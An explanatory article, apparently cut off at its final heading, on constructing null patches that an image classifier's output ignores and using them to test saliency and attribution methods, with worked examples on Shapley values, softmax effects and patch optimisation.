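# Null features for image classifiers: making patches that an output ignores and using them to test saliency explanations

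## What a null feature is and why tests of saliency explanations use one

In research on image classifiers, a null feature is a patch of pixels that has almost no effect on a chosen output of the classifier. Researchers make one by keeping the trained network fixed and optimising the pixels until the output is nearly the same with the patch as without it. They then use the patch to test saliency explanations, which are heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture led a network to its answer. A map that highlights the patch appears to be wrong, because the patch barely affected the output.

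### Logits and attribution maps

An image classifier is a function from pixels to class scores. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, returns 1,000 raw scores, called logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

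Softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the classes. With two classes at logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. If the second logit falls to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.88, although its own logit has not changed. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits when optimising images to raise the score of a single class.

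An attribution map, or saliency map, gives every pixel a score for how much it contributed to one chosen output, usually the logit of one class. Measuring that contribution means comparing the output with what it would have been otherwise, but a network requires all 150,528 input numbers, so a pixel has to be replaced with something rather than left out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore defines attribution relative to a baseline, a reference image that stands for "feature absent", and suggests a black image for object recognition. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) uses random noise, and other researchers prefer a blurred copy of the picture.

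### Nine ways to draw the map

Khakzar and colleagues used null patches to score nine methods. Four of them send a signal backwards through the network, from the logit to the pixels. The simplest is Gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes when a pixel changes slightly; Simonyan and colleagues take the largest rate among the pixel's three colour channels. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which alters the backward pass at each ReLU, a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. It blocks the signal if either the unit's input or the signal arriving from the layer above is negative, so the result is no longer a true gradient.

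Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradients along a straight line from the reference input to the picture and multiplies each pixel's average by the total change in that pixel. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the reference. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented DeepSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier technique that traces this same difference back through the layers, and approximates Shapley values, which share credit according to a rule from game theory.

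Three more methods use values from inside the network. GradCAM weights the activations of the last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the picture) by the gradient of the class logit, which yields a coarse map. GradCAM++ sums the activations by a different rule and can work at any layer. FullGrad combines gradients with bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, from all layers.

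The last two methods search for a region that suffices for the prediction. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) replaces internal features with noise and keeps the smallest region that preserves the predictive information. Extremal Perturbation searches the image itself for the smallest area that maintains the output when the rest is masked.

### The missing answer key

These methods often give different answers about the same picture. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured this disagreement on ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier. They ranked pixels by Integrated Gradients and again by SmoothGrad, which averages Gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (0.001). LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole segments of a picture instead of single pixels, agreed far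 better, with a correlation of about 0.90. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into disagreement between explanations in their own work.

Disagreement between explanations does not by itself show that any method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each feature. With (1, 0) as the reference, it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second, since only the second has changed. Both results are correct for the reference used.

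Finding out which maps are wrong requires "ground truth", a correct answer to compare them with. One can draw a box around the dog and measure how much attribution falls inside, but the box only shows where the dog is, and the network may have recognised the picture by the grass. Sundararajan and colleagues faced this problem with a cabbage butterfly, where their map also marked the leaf it sat on and they could not rule out that the leaf had helped. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) still reports localisation scores but treats the boxes as a proxy, because a faithful map scores badly if the classifier relies on context, while an unfaithful one can score well. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls ground truth on real-world datasets "fundamentally ill-defined", because a model may rely on shortcuts that no person would think of.

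Another approach is to blank out the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the logit falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the logit could fall just because the altered images look unlike anything in the training data.

### Coalitions and the null player axiom

Game theory provides a more modest standard for checking explanations. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a payoff together should divide it. For a classifier, the features are the players and the logit is the payoff. A coalition is a set of features left in place while the reference input replaces the rest. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the logit when that feature joins the coalition, averaged over every order in which the features could join.

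The null player axiom is one of the rules behind this value. It requires feature i to receive an attribution of zero if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S that lacks i, where v(S) is the logit when coalition S is present.

Two features are enough to illustrate the condition. Suppose a noise image can contain patch A, patch B or both, and the logit for some class takes the following invented values.

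| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a null player | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| B duplicates A | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A and B work only together | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The effects of B cancel out | 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

In the second row, removing B from the full picture changes nothing, but adding B on its own raises the logit from 2 to 9. A tester who only tried the removal would wrongly call B unimportant. Khakzar and colleagues use repeated features like these to argue that a single removal is not enough to define importance. In the third row, B does nothing on its own but adds 7 when A is present. The first row is the only one where B changes nothing in either test.

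The fourth row shows that the converse of the axiom is false. Patch B adds 3 when it is alone and subtracts 3 when A is present, so its average contribution is zero even though it affects the output. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that although a null player must score zero, a score of zero does not prove that a feature contributes nothing.

Checking whether one of n features is null means testing it with all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other features. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) puts the practical limit for exact Shapley values at 20 to 25 features, and an image has far too many pixels to treat each one as a feature. If the features are two patches, each patch has only two coalitions to test.

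Sundararajan and colleagues introduced a closely related axiom to deep learning as Sensitivity(b), which requires that a variable always receive zero attribution if the network's function does not depend mathematically on it. The terminology is somewhat inconsistent. Ancona and colleagues state this condition under the heading "null player". Sarpong and Commey call it the "differentiable analogue" of the game-theoretic rule and use "dummy" and "null player" as synonyms. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) distinguishes the two terms, using "dummy" for a player who receives a non-zero constant.

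Sensitivity(b) applies only to a variable that the function does not depend on for any picture. A null player only has to make no difference in the coalitions formed from one picture and one reference. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁x₂(1 − x₂), with the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0). Switching x₂ between 0 and 1 never changes f, whether x₁ is 0 or 1, so x₂ is a null player. But f does vary with x₂ between 0 and 1, and Integrated Gradients, which passes through those values, assigns x₂ an attribution of −1/6. This does not contradict the proof that Integrated Gradients satisfies Sensitivity(b), because f depends on x₂ and so the condition does not apply.

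The network processes a null patch's pixels, as it does x₂, so proofs about a method do not establish how the method will treat the patch. Approximation can also make a method behave differently from what was proved. DeepSHAP combines Shapley values layer by layer with the chain rule, but Ancona and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values in general. Khakzar and colleagues test axioms by experiment because of this kind of discrepancy.

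### Why begin with pixels that do not matter

A complete answer key would state how much each pixel contributed, but writing one requires deciding how to divide credit among features that act together. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, while the Shapley approach splits it equally. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

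Most of that argument does not apply to a null player, because every method that satisfies the axiom must give it zero, however the method divides the rest. A tester can also check directly that a patch is null by running the network with and without it and comparing the logits. Finally, a programmer can write the change in output as a quantity to minimise, so an optimiser can search for pixels that leave the output the same.

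A null patch tests for only one kind of mistake. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, distinguish false positives, where a method gives high attribution to unimportant features, from false negatives, where it gives low attribution to important ones. Null patches expose only false positives. As Yang and Kim note, a method that returned a blank map for every picture would pass any test that simply rewards low scores on unimportant pixels, yet it would be useless. A more sensible test compares the patch's attribution with the attribution that the same method gives elsewhere or at another time.

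Within that limit, a conspicuous null patch can expose attribution methods that merely highlight whatever is eye-catching. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that benchmarks may overrate attribution methods when the important structure also stands out visually, as an artificial lesion inserted into a medical scan does. A method that highlights whatever stands out would find the lesion and score well, but it would be marked down for highlighting an eye-catching patch that has no effect on the output.

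### From a dog in a landscape to patches on noise

Yang and Kim, then at Google Brain, built the earlier of the two main experiments in 2019. Most of their benchmark relies on networks they trained on photographs of scenes with objects pasted in, but one part works with any classifier whose gradients are available. For that part, they placed a dog in a scene and optimised its pixels, staying close to the original dog, until the logits were nearly the same as without it. In their example, the logit vector moved by a distance of 0.2, compared with its length of 31.9. They deliberately kept the patch recognisable as a dog, because a person who saw the dog highlighted in a saliency map would naturally conclude that the network had used it.

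Khakzar and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and the Mila institute in Quebec, tied the idea to the null player axiom in 2022. They replaced the landscape with random noise, which also served as the reference input, and optimised two patches on it. The contributing patch raises the logit for the class being explained. Adding the null patch barely changes that logit, whether or not the contributing patch is present, which covers both coalitions. The same optimisation makes the null patch raise the logit of a different class, so it is null only for the class being explained, whereas Yang and Kim designed their dog to leave every logit unchanged.

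## Deciding what the output must ignore

A patch is null only for a particular output of a particular network, compared with a particular reference input. The tester has to choose all three before optimising the patch.

### One logit or all of them

Yang and Kim held all ten logits nearly fixed in a network that sorted pictures into ten kinds of scene. In their example, the vector of logits moved a distance of 0.2, so no single logit changed by more than that. The probabilities and the loss depend only on the logits, so they stay nearly the same too. Because the patch barely changes any logit, a tester can use it to check an explanation of any class.

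Holding one logit fixed is a weaker constraint than holding all of them fixed, and it lets the optimiser change the others. Khakzar and colleagues use this to make a patch that is null for class a but strongly activates class b. The patch is then a null feature when explaining class a and a major contributor when explaining class b, which reveals any method that marks it regardless of class. A patch that left every logit unchanged could not provide this contrast, and on ImageNet it would have to satisfy 1,000 conditions at once.

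### Logits or probabilities

Much of that freedom disappears if the output that must stay fixed is a softmax probability. Suppose a network has two classes, and a picture with only the contributing patch has logits of 9 for class a and 2 for class b. The probability of a is then 0.999. Adding a patch that raises b's logit to 9 and leaves a's unchanged lowers a's probability to 0.5, even though the patch is null for a's logit.

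To keep the probability at 0.999, the optimiser would also have to raise a's logit to 16, and the patch would become a strong contributor to the class it should not affect. With a thousand classes, it could lower some of the other logits instead, but this would help very little because probabilities add up to 1. While a keeps 0.999, b can have at most 0.001, so its logit has to stay at least about 7 below a's.

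Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, differentiate the softmax to find the size of this effect. With z for logits and y for probabilities, the result is:

∂y_c/∂z_c = y_c(1 − y_c), and ∂y_c/∂z_i = −y_c y_i for any other class i.

The second expression is always negative, so raising one class's logit lowers the probabilities of all the other classes. When a and b each have a probability of 0.5, raising b's logit by 0.1 lowers a's probability by about 0.025.

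Lerma and Lucas still generally favour probabilities. The loss that trains a classifier compares its probabilities with the labels. They show that the gradient of the correct class's probability is enough to compute the gradient of this loss, but the gradient of its logit is not. They also point out that adding the same amount t to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. If t depends on a patch, the patch changes every logit without changing any probability.

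*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by adding to every logit a term that depends on one corner of the network's final pooling layer. The heat maps computed from logits became strongly distorted, while those computed from probabilities did not change. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every picture and still differ in which patches are null for a logit. Yang and Kim hold all the logits fixed, which makes a patch null for both the logits and the probabilities, because the probabilities cannot change unless some logit does.

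*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that whether to explain a class's logit or its probability is still debated. Most methods use the logit, but the paper warns that a logit map can also highlight regions that belong to other classes. It proves that a GradCAM map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the chosen class's logit map and each other class's logit map. If a patch is null for the logit of class a but activates class b, an accurate logit map would give it a score of zero for a and a positive score for b. The difference is negative, so the probability map should mark the patch as evidence against a. This is correct because the patch lowers the probability of a, but a tester who expected zero would count it as an error.

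This confusion can easily arise because attribution methods often do not distinguish clearly between the two outputs, as *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes. In its experiments, GradCAM and related methods tended to do better when explaining probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. Lerma and Lucas recommend roughly the opposite. They argue that GradCAM's gradients vanish when a probability is close to its limit, and that Integrated Gradients is less prone to this problem. Either way, a null-patch test is fair only if every method explains the output for which the patch is null.

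### Three strengths of functional null

The next choice is how strongly the output must ignore the patch. In *Null importance*, Garvesh Raskutti, Kris Sankaran and Jiaxin Ye define three "functional" nulls, which depend only on the prediction function f, not on data.

- A feature is a *global* functional null if f never depends on it. Some function g of the other inputs gives the same output as f for every possible input.
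- A feature is a *local* functional null at a picture x if such a g exists for all inputs in some neighbourhood of x.
- A feature is a *pointwise* functional null at x if the partial derivative of f with respect to that feature is zero at x.

For smooth functions, a global null is also a local null everywhere, and a local null is also a pointwise null. Neither implication runs backwards. The function x² has a slope of zero at x = 0, yet it changes as soon as x moves. A ReLU is completely flat around x = −1, so x is a local null there, but the output starts to grow once x passes zero. (The terminology wavers within the paper itself: its discussion of saliency maps uses "local" for a zero gradient, which its own definition calls pointwise.)

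A pixel can be important even when its gradient is zero. *Null importance* includes an experiment on ten handwritten zeros, five that a small network classified with the highest probability and five with the lowest. The gradient maps for the high-probability images were close to zero because the output had saturated. By the pointwise standard, nearly every pixel in those images would count as null, including the strokes that form the digit. Softmax alone can make the gradients this small, since the factor y_c(1 − y_c) is only about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999.

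### Present or absent

Null patches rely on a different condition, which compares the output with the patch present and with it absent, and places no requirement on partial settings in between. Yang and Kim apply this condition in one picture, and Khakzar and colleagues apply it in every coalition they list.

A function much like the earlier x₁ + x₁x₂(1 − x₂) shows how far this is from the functional nulls. Let a stand for the contributing patch and p for the null patch, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the output be

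f(a, p) = 3a + 4ap(1 − p).

The output is 3 when a is present and 0 when a is absent, whether or not p is present. These are the only two coalitions p can join, so p is a null player.

The partial derivative with respect to p is 4a(1 − 2p), which equals −4 when both patches are present. So p is not a pointwise null at (1, 1), and therefore cannot be a local or global null either. Halfway between absent and present, at p = ½, the output is 4 instead of 3. In a real picture, this would mean blending the patch half and half with the noise behind it. No coalition contains such a blend, so the null player condition does not cover it.

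The function also shows how the two weaker functional nulls differ. At (0, 1) the slope in p is zero, so p is a pointwise null there. But every neighbourhood of that point includes small positive values of a, for which p affects the output, so p is not a local null.

The opposite mismatch can also happen. The table keeps a present and compares four possible ways for the output to vary with p.

| Output | Slope at p = 1 | Flat around p = 1? | Output at p = 0 | Output at p = 1 |
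|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4p(1 − p) | −4 | No | 3 | 3 |
| p²(3 − 2p) | 0 | No | 0 | 1 |
| min(2p, 1) | 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | 3 | 3 |

In the second and third rows, the entire output comes from the patch, yet the gradient at the finished picture is zero. Only a global null, as in the last row, is certain to give the same output whether the patch is present or absent. A zero gradient is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a null patch.

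Yang and Kim explain in an appendix why their dog can have a non-zero gradient. Their intuition is that the optimiser moves the picture perpendicular to the gradient. Suppose the output has slopes of 2 and −1 with respect to two pixels. Increasing the first pixel by 1 and the second by 2 changes the output by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, to a first approximation, although neither slope is zero. Training a network on pictures in which a dog appears in every class, by contrast, makes its gradient with respect to the dog small. An optimiser that works on a fixed network cannot reshape the gradient in this way. Yang and Kim therefore expect a good method's attribution to stay about the same when they add the dog, but do not require it to be near zero.

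### Patches, pixels and coalitions

The two pixels in that example are null as a pair, but the first raises the output by 2 and the second lowers it by 2. Treating a patch as a single feature hides such effects. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, formalize this as a "reduced game", which merges several players into one. Each coalition in the reduced game includes all of the merged players or none of them, so it contains no information about how part of a patch affects the output.

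A patch that is null as a whole can thus consist entirely of pixels that matter, and a map that gave one pixel +2 and the other −2 would be correct for both. But if every pixel is a null player in the game whose players are single pixels, the whole patch must be null too, because adding its pixels one at a time never changes the output. *Dimensions of Power* warns more generally that a different grouping creates a different game, and that scores from two groupings are not directly comparable.

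Researchers accept this loss of detail because each of n features has 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, which soon become too many to check. With eleven patches, each patch has 1,024. If each of the 2,500 pixels in a 50 × 50 null patch counted as a feature, alongside one contributing patch, each pixel would have 2²⁵⁰⁰ coalitions, a number with 753 digits. Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge that even a few more patches make the optimisation harder, because each interaction adds a term to the function being minimised.

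Checking only the complete picture takes much less computation, but it can miss effects that appear in smaller coalitions, as the duplicated patch showed. Yang and Kim's condition checks only the complete picture. It shows that the dog makes almost no difference when the whole landscape is present, but not whether it would make a difference if part of the landscape were missing. This limitation matters for any attribution method that blanks out parts of the picture.

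The coalitions also depend on what "absent" means. Gevaert and Saeys illustrate this with max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 2). If the reference value is 0 for both variables, adding x₁ leaves the output at 2 when x₂ is present but raises it from 0 to 1 when x₂ is absent, so x₁ is not null. If the reference value for x₂ is 1 instead, the output when x₂ is absent is 1 with or without x₁, so x₁ becomes a null player even though the function and the input are the same. Similarly, a patch that is null on random noise may have an effect on a black background. Khakzar and colleagues say that their framework does not depend on which reference the tester picks, but the patch is null only with respect to the reference used to make it.

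### What the model ignores and what the label depends on

The word "uninformative" usually refers to a patch's relation to the label, not to the model. *Null importance* defines two statistical nulls of this kind. A marginal null is a feature that is independent of the label, and a conditional null is a feature that adds no information about the label once all the other features are known. Both definitions depend on the data distribution and don't require a model.

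A feature can be informative even if the model ignores it. Suppose x₁, x₂ and the label are always equal in the data, and the model returns x₂. Then x₁ predicts the label perfectly but is a global functional null. Yang and Kim's dog may well be a similar case, since a dog is more likely to appear in a living room than on a coral reef, whether or not a scene classifier uses it.

The model can also use a feature that adds no information. If it returns ½x₁ + ½x₂ for the same data, each variable is a conditional null, because either one is enough to determine the label. The model still depends on both variables. For example, it returns 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for (2, 0). An observer can't discover this from the original data alone, because the two variables never differ there. Someone has to construct an input such as (2, 0), just as researchers construct images to find out what a classifier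 responds to.

Interactions can also make a marginal null misleading. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coin flips comes up heads. Each flip alone is independent of the label, so both are marginal nulls, but a model must use both to predict the label.

The paper proves that the global functional null and the conditional statistical null coincide when the label is an exact function of the features, that function is sufficiently regular, and each feature can still vary when the others are known. Photographs fit the last condition poorly because neighbouring pixels largely predict one another. A trained classifier is also not the function that produced the labels. For patches on random noise, the statistical question hardly makes sense, because a noise picture has no true label for a patch to be informative about.

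### Unused variables that receive credit

Statistical dependence between features can still affect an attribution through the rule for removing features. Gevaert and Saeys show this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, a model that never uses x₂. They assume that x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation σ. They use "conditional" Shapley values rather than replacing missing variables with a reference value. The value of a coalition is then the model's expected output given the variables that are present.

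At the input (0, 1), the expected output is 0 when neither variable is present. It is also 0 whenever x₁ is present, with or without x₂, because the model returns x₁, which is 0. With only x₂ present, the expected output is the correlation σ, since x₂ = 1 makes a positive x₁ more likely if the correlation is positive. So x₂ adds σ when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, which gives it a Shapley value of σ/2. With a correlation of 0.8, x₂ receives a score of 0.4 even though the model never uses it. The Shapley value of x₁ is −σ/2. (Gevaert and Saeys print −σ/2 for x₂, but their definitions give the positive sign; this doesn't affect their argument, which requires only a nonzero value.)

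This does not violate the null player axiom. Although x₂ is a global functional null of the model, adding it to the empty coalition changes the value, so it is not a null player in this game. Gevaert and Saeys therefore propose a separate "functional null" axiom, which requires zero attribution for any variable that the model does not depend on. They do not insist that every good method satisfy it. In what they call the "indirect influence debate", some researchers consider it reasonable to credit a variable closely correlated with one the model uses.

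Replacing missing variables with reference values removes the effect. The coalition containing only x₂ then has the same value as the empty coalition, because the model receives the reference value of x₁ in both, so x₂ is a null player. Khakzar and colleagues' null patch is a null player in a game of this kind, with random noise as the reference. Filling in a missing region with values that are likely given the surrounding pixels defines a different game, and we would have to check again whether the patch is null.

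## Optimising the patch

An ImageNet classifier maps the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image to 1,000 logits, so there are always some changes to the image that barely affect the logits. The optimiser searches for one that is also large, visible and confined to a single region.

### How much room there is

Let δ be a small change to the 150,528 input values, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each logit with respect to each input value. The logits change by approximately Jδ. Setting Jδ = 0 gives 1,000 equations, one per logit, in 150,528 unknowns. Each equation removes at most one dimension from the solutions, so at least 149,528 independent directions leave every logit unchanged to first order.

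A patch can alter only its own pixels, so it has fewer directions to change in than a whole image. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 numbers, which leaves at least 6,500 directions if all 1,000 logits have to stay fixed, 7,490 for a classifier with ten classes and 7,499 for a single logit. An 18 by 18 patch has only 972 numbers, so there may be no direction that keeps all 1,000 logits fixed.

The count does not depend on what the network has learned. Khakzar and colleagues note that their method would also work on a network with random weights, although the patches would not look like anything recognisable.

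The approximation Jδ is reliable only close to the starting picture. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses the same matrix to study networks that predict brain activity, and warns that the analysis assumes a linear model and may break down where the network is strongly nonlinear. Adding a visible dog changes the picture a lot, so an optimiser has to take many small steps and recalculate J at the new picture after each one.

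*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) turned this idea into an algorithm that repeatedly steps at right angles to the local gradient. The algorithm found paths between pictures that look extremely different to a person, and the network's confidence hardly changed along these paths. Confidence also stayed nearly constant along the straight line between the two pictures, which is made up of blends of them. The experiment changed whole pictures and measured confidence, instead of changing patches and measuring a logit, but it shows that a picture can move far from its starting point with almost no effect on the output.

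### Excessive invariance

Networks can also ignore changes that would matter a great deal to a person doing the same task. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this excessive invariance and demonstrates it with an invertible classifier. The network turns a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as logits and ignores the rest. For a 224 by 224 picture, the ignored part would have 149,528 numbers, the same figure as before.

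The researchers combined the logits of one picture with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the logits of the first. The network was about as accurate as two standard classifiers. Its first guess was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18.

An ordinary network can't be inverted, so for ResNet-152, gradient descent adjusted the pixels of one picture until its logits approximately matched those of another. The loss was the mean squared difference between the two sets of logits. Making a null patch takes nearly the same calculation, but only one region of the picture may change, and the target is the logits of the picture without the patch.

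Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers. Once a few features predict the label, this loss does not push the network to use the others. They added a single pixel, whose position revealed the class, to each handwritten digit in a training set. A ResNet trained on these pictures made no errors on them, but it got 73.8% of test pictures wrong when the extra pixel was absent. Guessing among ten digits would get about 90% wrong, so the network had learned little about the shapes of the digits.

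A null patch does not have to be faint or shapeless. The choice of network may affect how easy it is to make one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true label but not the prediction.

### A dog added to a landscape

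Yang and Kim (2019), in *BIM*, the first version of their paper, describe the dog as a change δ added to a scene x. In the final version, the optimiser looks for the δ that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ − η₁‖δ‖ + R,

where f returns all the logits and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

The first term measures how far the logits move. Taken alone, it has a useless solution, δ = 0, which leaves the scene as it was. The second term rules this out by rewarding larger changes, and η₁ = 0.01 sets the size of the reward. R is a penalty with two parts:

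R = η₂ Σ [(x + δ − p_max)⁺ + (p_min − x − δ)⁺] + η₃ Σ δ ⊙ (1 − M).

The superscript + replaces negative numbers with zero, M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch region and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

The first part of R keeps pixel values within the valid range, for example from 0 to 255. If a scene pixel has the value 200 and δ adds 80, the result exceeds the limit by 25 and the penalty is 25η₂. Without this penalty, the reward for size would let δ grow without limit.

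The second part is meant to keep the rest of the scene unchanged. As printed, it sums the signed changes, so the optimiser could lower the loss by darkening everything around the dog. The penalty needs absolute values or squares. A simpler solution is to update only the pixels inside the region, as Khakzar and colleagues do. Yang and Kim do not give values for η₂ and η₃.

Plain gradient descent minimises the whole loss L, replacing δ with δ − λ ∂L/∂δ at each step. The default step size λ is 500, but each step changes the patch only slightly because the gradients are small. The gradient of η₁‖δ‖ always has length η₁ = 0.01, so the reward term moves the patch by a distance of 500 × 0.01 = 5 per step. Spread evenly over 7,500 pixel values, that is about 0.06 of a brightness level each.

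*BIM* prints the loss with both norms squared. With the same settings, the squared reward alone would multiply δ by 1 + 2 × 500 × 0.01 = 11 at every step, and the other terms would be unlikely to offset that growth. The published settings make more sense with the unsquared loss.

The loss has no term that rewards δ for looking like a dog, so Yang and Kim start from a dog and let the optimiser settle on a nearby solution. For a two-pixel example, suppose again that the output has slopes of 2 and −1, and that δ starts at (1, 0), which raises the output by 2. Descending on the first term moves δ in the direction (−2, 1), and the effect on the output reaches zero at δ = (0.2, 0.4). The patch has lost more than half its length because requiring zero effect on the output removes one of only two dimensions.

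In a linear network with ten logits and 7,500 pixel values, ten conditions would remove an average of 10/7,500, or 0.13%, of the squared length of a randomly chosen δ. Real networks are not linear and a dog is not a random δ, but the calculation helps show how the dog can lose nearly all its effect on the logits and still look like a dog.

Yang and Kim started with a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and fine-tuned it on their ten scenes. The Python Package Index entry for their software package, *BAM*, lists 100 pictures of bamboo forest without a dog and 100 with an optimised dog. The network for this test was trained only on scenes without pasted objects, so its insensitivity to the dog comes from the choice of δ.

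The method needs gradients. A tester without them could estimate them by changing one pixel value at a time, but a 50 by 50 patch would require 7,500 runs of the network for every step. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) presents a more practical search that uses no gradients. It looks for very different pictures that produce the same response in a chosen unit, and was first tested on 77 output units of a ResNet-50. A similar search might produce null patches for a network that a tester can only query, but it would have to hold several logits or coalitions steady at once.

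### Two patches on noise

Khakzar and colleagues solve two optimisation problems concurrently. Let X be the noise image, c the contributing patch and n the null patch. X{c, n} is the noise image with both patches in place, X{c} and X{n} have one patch each, and Φ_a is the logit for class a. The contributing patch solves

minimise over c: L_a(c),

and the null patch solves

minimise over n: L_b(n) + [Φ_a(X{c, n}) − Φ_a(X{c})]² + [Φ_a(X{n}) − Φ_a(X)]².

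L_a and L_b are losses that make each patch activate its own class. They can be either the negative of the logit, which pushes the logit as high as possible, or a loss that brings the output to a chosen constant.

L_b prevents the null patch from vanishing. Without it, the optimiser could bring both squared terms to zero by reproducing the noise that was already there. L_b has the same purpose as the reward for size in the dog's loss, but it is more specific because it requires the patch to affect the network without affecting its output for class a.

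The first squared term compares the two pictures that contain the contributing patch. Without it, the null patch could strengthen or suppress the contributing patch while leaving the output on plain noise unchanged. The second squared term tests the null patch on plain noise. Without it, the null patch could be a substitute for the contributing patch, raising class a by itself but adding nothing when the contributing patch is present.

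In another experiment, Khakzar and colleagues produce such substitutes deliberately. They optimise two patches for the same class and require each to add nothing when the other is present, but not when it appears alone. Either patch is then enough for the prediction. The loss for a null patch looks similar but has an extra squared term, which accounts for much of the difference between a feature that the network could do without and one that has no effect.

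Each squared term measures how much adding the null patch changes the logit for class a. Suppose this logit is 2 on plain noise, 9 with the contributing patch, 2.5 with the null patch and 8 with both. The squared terms are (8 − 9)² = 1 with the contributing patch present and (2.5 − 2)² = 0.25 without it, so eliminating the first would reduce the loss more.

Each minimisation changes only its own patch. If an optimiser could also change the contributing patch c to reduce the squared terms, it might make c hide the effects of the null patch n. However, c keeps changing during the optimisation, so n has to keep adapting until c settles.

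The contributing patch is not constrained for class b and may affect it, so the pair tests explanations of class a. For an experiment that explains both classes, Khakzar and colleagues add a squared term to each patch's loss. This term penalises any change the patch makes to the other patch's class output when the other patch is already present. The loss does not include the other coalition, in which the patch is added to plain noise, so these patches satisfy a weaker condition than the null patch.

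### An untrained network as the source of the patch

Optimising the pixels directly can easily lead to what Khakzar and colleagues call "local and trivial solutions". To avoid these, they use a deep image prior, in which a decoder (a convolutional network that turns a list of random numbers into an image) generates the patch. The decoder starts with random weights and uses no training pictures. The optimiser adjusts the decoder's weights until the patch has the desired effect on the classifier, while the random input and the classifier's weights stay fixed.

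The technique comes from image restoration, where an untrained network can remove noise or fill in missing areas. Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, attribute its success to the implicit bias of convolutional networks, which lets it reconstruct an image from a single measurement without a training set. Such a network produces images with smooth, natural-looking structure more readily than some other kinds.

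Let A be the matrix of derivatives of the patch's pixels with respect to the decoder's weights, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Gradient descent on the pixels with step size λ changes them by −λg. By the chain rule, descent on the weights changes the pixels by approximately −λAAᵀg, so pixels that share weights tend to move together.

In an extreme case, two neighbouring pixels both equal a single weight. If the loss has slopes of 3 and −1 with respect to the pixels, descent on the pixels themselves would move them in opposite directions. The weight has a slope of 3 − 1 = 2, so descent on the weight moves both pixels by −2λ. The part of the gradient that would make the pixels differ cancels out. A real decoder has far more weights and can still draw fine detail, but less readily.

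TU Berlin's *Deep Image Prior (DIP) and Deep Decoder*, a university course text, notes that this method needs a separate optimisation for each image, which takes minutes on a graphics processor. It also warns that a network left running too long will reproduce the noise in a damaged picture. A null patch has no noisy original to copy, so this problem does not carry over directly. But the prior only makes some patches easier to reach, and a long enough run may still find the others.

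Khakzar and colleagues say their framework does not require patches to look like recognisable objects. The prior is mainly meant to help the optimisation succeed, though recognisable patches are also convenient for people looking at the heat maps.

### Moving the patch around

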